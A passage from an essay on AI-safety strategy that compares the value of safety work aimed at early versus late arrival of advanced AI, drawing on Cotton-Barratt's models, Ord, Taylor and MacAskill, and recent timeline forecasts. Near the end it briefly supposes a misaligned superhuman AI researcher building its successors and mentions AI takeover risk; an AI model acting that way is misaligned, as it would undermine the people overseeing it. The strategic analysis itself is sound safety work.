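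Saving also affects what other people do. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, points out that a patient funder must consider how the timing of his spending changes the spending of less patient funders of the same cause. In a discussion of *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell estimates that a perfectly patient funder who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich but impatient funder should wait about fifty years before starting to spend. If the cause is raising human consumption in general, the wait might be a thousand years, and the fund would probably not survive that long.

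Cotton-Barratt's models leave out the possibility that when a large funder pays for safety research, others decide the problem no longer needs them. If this happened equally in both scenarios, the comparison would stay the same. But the loss would probably be greater in AI-later because others have more time to enter or leave the field. That would favour AI-soon.

### Whether the scenarios are independent

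The growth model also assumes that work on one scenario does nothing for the other. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) notes that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

Suppose a unit of work on AI-soon also does as much for AI-later as a fraction *s* of a unit aimed there directly, while a unit of work on AI-later does as much for AI-soon as a fraction *t* of a unit. With the growth model's medians, and the value of AI-later set at 1, the totals are

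work on AI-soon: 0.66 + *s*

work on AI-later: 1 + 0.66*t*

If *t* is zero, AI-soon comes out ahead once *s* exceeds about a third. If the two fractions are equal, both totals rise but AI-later stays ahead, unless everything carries over, in which case they tie. So AI-soon can come out ahead only if *s* and *t* differ.

There is some reason to expect that preparing for AI to arrive soon helps more if it arrives later than the reverse. Researchers and institutions that work on the early scenario can still help later, while much of the work suited to the later scenario takes too long to help if AI arrives soon. Forethought gives the example of outreach to school and university students, which is much less valuable if AI can do all AI research by 2027 than if that takes until 2035 or 2045.

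But technical results may go out of date. Cook and Corlouer guess that only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if general AI did not arrive until 2050. Even 30 per cent is just short of the third needed to change the growth model's result. People and institutions may stay useful longer than their findings, so early work that trains researchers seems more likely to help in both scenarios than work that only solves problems in current systems. Some work for long timelines also has to start early, and people who concentrate on AI-soon cannot postpone all of it without some loss.

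A related assumption is that nobody can change how likely each scenario is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against this in their 2014 post on takeoff speeds. Technical researchers may reasonably plan for a fast takeoff, because extra work matters most in that scenario. But people who choose the overall strategy should not assume one, since their choices may affect its probability.

The same applies to arrival dates. In the earlier example of a problem of unknown difficulty, the chance of success was one third with 100 researcher-years and two thirds with 1,000. If AI-soon will receive 100 researcher-years and AI-later 1,000, a policy that moved one percentage point of probability from AI-soon to AI-later would raise the overall chance of success by a third of a percentage point, with no safety research beyond what people would do anyway in the time gained. Cook and Corlouer doubt that funders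 can delay AI by much, especially if it is close, and note that heavy spending on safety could even attract more investment in AI.

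## Use in AI-safety strategy, 2015 to 2026

### Early reception

Cotton-Barratt's report drew only a few comments when he announced it online. One reader asked what work on the scenario where AI arrives soon would look like, and whether existing research already counted. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had avoided taking a position because the answer affects the models' estimates but not their structure. He suggested studying the designs most likely to produce general AI, working on ways to contain an AI, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. He thought all of this could be worth trying even if it turned out to be useless.

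The reader had found a real difficulty, because nobody can estimate how much more work AI-later has received than AI-soon without first deciding which work counts toward each.

Ord responded in a note at the end of his 2014 essay, where he described early direct work as a hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected. He said the extra value this gives early work "can be a large effect", but he kept his main recommendation of more meta-level work over the following decade.

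People later cited the report for a stronger claim than it makes. In an online debate about AI timelines, one participant wrote that anyone who thinks both an urgent and a distant danger possible will put almost all their effort into the urgent one. Another participant, asked for the argument, called Cotton-Barratt's report "the standard cite" but added that it largely favors neither and recommends a portfolio. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, follows the report more closely. The entry, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, cites it for "basic quantitative models" of how to balance work aimed at different dates.

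### The 2026 debate about leverage

By 2026, other writers were taking the neglectedness argument as given and looking for considerations it omits. One example is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note that Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill published in January, after Cotton-Barratt had commented on a draft. Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might be doing all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and consider only leverage, in the sense of Cotton-Barratt's 2017 talk.

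Taylor and MacAskill accept that early AI is more neglected. They also think an AI takeover is more likely if AI comes early, which leaves more risk to remove. But if AI comes later, people have more time to build up money, staff and understanding, as Ord argued in 2014.

Taylor and MacAskill also consider how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Cotton-Barratt's models assume that averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever the danger comes, whereas Taylor and MacAskill multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future it would save. To estimate that value, each gave probabilities for four conditions. Every probability assumes no AI takeover and that the conditions above it in the table hold.

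| Condition (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can reach agreements with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
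| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

(The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16.)

Taylor's totals are roughly four to five times MacAskill's, but both rank 2035 highest. If AI comes by 2027, they worry most that a few people will seize power. If it comes by 2045, they expect China to have more influence over the outcome. On their rounded totals, preventing a takeover is worth more in 2035 than in 2027, by 29 per cent for Taylor and 54 per cent for MacAskill. So 2027 has more leverage only for someone who could reduce the risk by at least that much more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one.

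This threshold is fairly low compared with the tenfold difference in total work in the 2015 medians. A correction as large as Taylor's or MacAskill's would cut AI-soon's lead in the direct-value model from 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6. They also warn that the same exercise done on a different day might have ranked 2027 first.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet the threshold for focusing on short timelines. They are less convinced about funders. If AI comes by 2027, the field will probably be short of trained people rather than money, and it is hard to see how it could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by then. They therefore think efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work towards the short end and funding towards the long end. This division is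 a judgement, because they did not estimate how much risk anyone could remove at each date.

They reach a different answer for work that would improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing AI-enabled coups. That work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, and they think humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI comes later. They tentatively recommend that people doing this work plan for AI more than ten years away.

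Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to hedge against early AI. He believes the people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on early AI, though he is unsure because it is hard to know everything they are doing. He suspects they undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

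One of Ord's examples is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have without that deadline.

That figure covers only the chance of being too late. Ord separately mentions that direct work is worth more now because the field is neglected, and the two effects compound. Suppose a quick project would be ten times as valuable if AI came within five years as it would be if AI came later. Its expected value is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. A slow project that is useless in the early case and equally good in the later one has an expected value of 0.8, or 29 per cent as much. It would have to be three and a half times as good to match the quick project. If the early advantage is threefold instead of tenfold, the slow project is worth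 57 per cent as much as the quick one and would have to be 1.75 times as good to match it.

Ord guesses that, even after allowing for AI timelines, people whose best option takes five to ten years should choose it in about half of cases. This is reasonable if, as he says, people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

Ord also shares Cotton-Barratt's 2015 worry about credibility. Many people heard of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very soon, and took its title as a firm prediction. Ord expects some of them to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes without such a transformation.

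### A calculation with leverage in it

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, June 2026) contains the most explicit recent calculation. Its author, who uses the name tlevin online, works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The essay proposes forecasting when the most important decisions about AI will happen, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Such decisions come both before and after AI arrives, so work done after it arrives still has value.

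In conversation, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supplied the rough division of importance in the table. Each period's share is its importance multiplied by its leverage, divided by the total of 103.3.

| Period | Importance | Leverage | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

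The essay applies this to a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. Without leverage, starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and studying first scores slightly more, 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With leverage, starting at once scores 90 and studying first still scores 63.

The leverage figures are the weak part, because they adapt the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and tlevin says they may be "totally wrong". If leverage before 2029 were 2 instead of 3, that period's share would be 34 per cent, and if it were 1, the share would be 20 per cent. Still, the ninefold difference between the earliest and latest periods is not far from the 2015 estimates, in which the medians for total work and relevance together give a factor of 15 in favour of AI-soon.

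The shares show where extra work does the most good, given what other people will do, not how the whole field should divide its work. If returns were logarithmic and work for one period did nothing for the others, a planner who could direct all present and future work on AI risk would divide it in proportion to each period's importance. Only 15 per cent would go to the years before 2029. The reason to do more than that now is the one Cotton-Barratt gives, that later recruits cannot add to the total for the earliest period. tlevin thinks the field's current division may already be close to the shares in the table.

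Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) adds option value, which none of these calculations includes. People who prepare for early AI can change plans if it arrives late, but those who prepare for late AI won't have time to change plans if it arrives early. Delaney also points out that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger may come from AI arriving unusually early. For very pessimistic people, the argument from the S-shaped curve instead favours preparing for late AI.

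Option value is weakest for the work that Ord wanted done first. Delaney notes that community building takes years and can't be rushed at the end. A task is urgent when it has little slack, and a distant deadline can leave less slack than a close one. A participant in the earlier online debate illustrated this with bread due in an hour, which may need a hot oven now, and coffee due in fifteen minutes, which can wait for five.

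Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines somewhat stronger overall and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. That would be around early 2029 on the Greenblatt forecast that tlevin uses, which gives a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. Delaney still thinks people should specialise, with employees of AI companies focusing on very short timelines and school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

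### The 2015 ratio with 2026 probabilities

The probability ratio in Cotton-Barratt's models had a median of 0.22 in 2015. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives a 28 per cent chance that this happens during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after, and 24 per cent later still. The first two terms add up to a 63 per cent chance before 2033, within the original AI-soon period, which ends in 2035. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore implies a ratio of at least 63/37, or 1.7, the same as the highest estimate in 2015.

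For anyone who shares that forecast, AI-soon as Cotton-Barratt defined it is now the likely scenario. The question of how to weigh an unlikely early danger against a likely later one arises again only if "soon" is defined as a shorter period. For example, Ord's one-in-five chance within five years gives a ratio of 0.25, almost the same as the 2015 median. The table combines the 2026 probabilities with the other medians from 2015. Values above 1 favour the early scenario.

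| Forecast | Early scenario | Probability ratio | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 researchers' median | Within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Within 5 years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Before 2033 | 1.7 | 26 | 5.1 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Before 2028 | 0.54 to 1.9 | 8 to 28 | 1.6 to 5.6 |

With Ord's probability, the two models give conflicting results, as they did in 2015. Excluding the 10 per cent probability he assigns to dates more than a century away raises his ratio to 0.29, still below the growth model's break-even value of 0.33. With either of the other forecasts, both models favour the early scenario.

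As the last row shows, this input can change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. In response, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance in November that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the ratio partly depends on what companies and governments decide.

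Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. He demands more of a single plan than Cotton-Barratt did, since a portfolio can include efforts that would each fail in one of the scenarios.

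The other 2015 medians have surely moved as well. The one for total work is the easiest to check roughly. If the field's total work grows at the 10 to 25 per cent a year that Taylor and MacAskill give for the effective altruism community, it will be 4 to 28 times as large if AI arrives in 20 years rather than five. That range includes the old median of 10. With Ord's probability and the old median for relevance, the direct-value model favours the five-year scenario at any ratio above about 2.7.

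The relevance of current safety research has probably shifted further towards scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. Researchers can now study systems that may be close to the dangerous ones, whereas Ord expects major changes in the core technology if advanced AI takes until 2035. He points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote.

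The balance of past work may have shifted towards AI-soon since 2015, when the median estimate was that AI-later had received three times as much work. If Ord is right that the safety community already leans towards early AI, the two scenarios may now have received equal amounts of work, or AI-soon may have received more. If the amounts are equal, the growth model with Ord's probability implies that work on AI-later is four times as valuable as work on AI-soon.

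The growth model is also hard to believe for a window of about one year, because someone who hears about AI safety in December 2026 is unlikely to become a useful researcher before 2028. The direct-value model is the better guide for a window that short.

### More money and AI labour

Both models depend on how much work other people will do later, which uncertain funding makes harder to predict. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a possible $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. If Taylor and MacAskill are right that the field cannot absorb such sums quickly, most of the money would fund work on AI that arrives later, making direct work on AI that arrives early comparatively more valuable.

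But the same money could disappear if AI progress slows. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter would have guessed a chance of at least 10 per cent. Chen suspects that the large individual funders of AI safety, like the companies' employees, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would cut funding in just those cases where AI takes longer, and Cotton-Barratt's expectation of a richer later scenario could be wrong. The risk is also a reason for funders not to keep everything they save for later in AI shares, although another commenter thought money might matter less after a crash.

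The other development is AI that can do safety research. Taylor and MacAskill note that once AI can do a job, a funder can use as many equally skilled AI workers as it has money for, without recruiting them. They think this favours funding work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrives later, because progress at the critical stage would probably be slower in those scenarios, leaving more time to use such workers.

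The effect of AI labour on the 2015 comparison depends on how much of it is available in each scenario. Suppose people will do 1,000 researcher-years of work if AI comes early and 10,000 if it comes late. If AI adds the equivalent of 10,000 years in both cases, the totals are 11,000 and 20,000. The ratio of late to early work falls from 10 to 1.8, and with the other 2015 medians unchanged, the later scenario comes out ahead in the direct-value model. If AI adds only 1,000 years in the early case but 100,000 in the late one, the ratio rises to 55 and the early scenario's lead is much larger than it was without AI labour.

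These calculations treat AI labour as a substitute for human labour. If people must still choose the problems and check the results, working out how to do this well would raise the value of all the AI systems' work, much as community building increases later human work. The AI systems must also be trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

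Safety research that runs mainly on computing power could also expand within a short window, because a company can reassign computers faster than it can train people. In Gan's model, a company diverts computing power from its customers to safety research early. This lowers a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance to 14 per cent. The same amount of computing power therefore removes 24 percentage points of risk in the more dangerous case and 11 in the safer one. If early AI is the more dangerous kind, as Taylor and MacAskill expect, this larger reduction is a further reason to prepare for it, provided companies are willing to divert the computing power in time.
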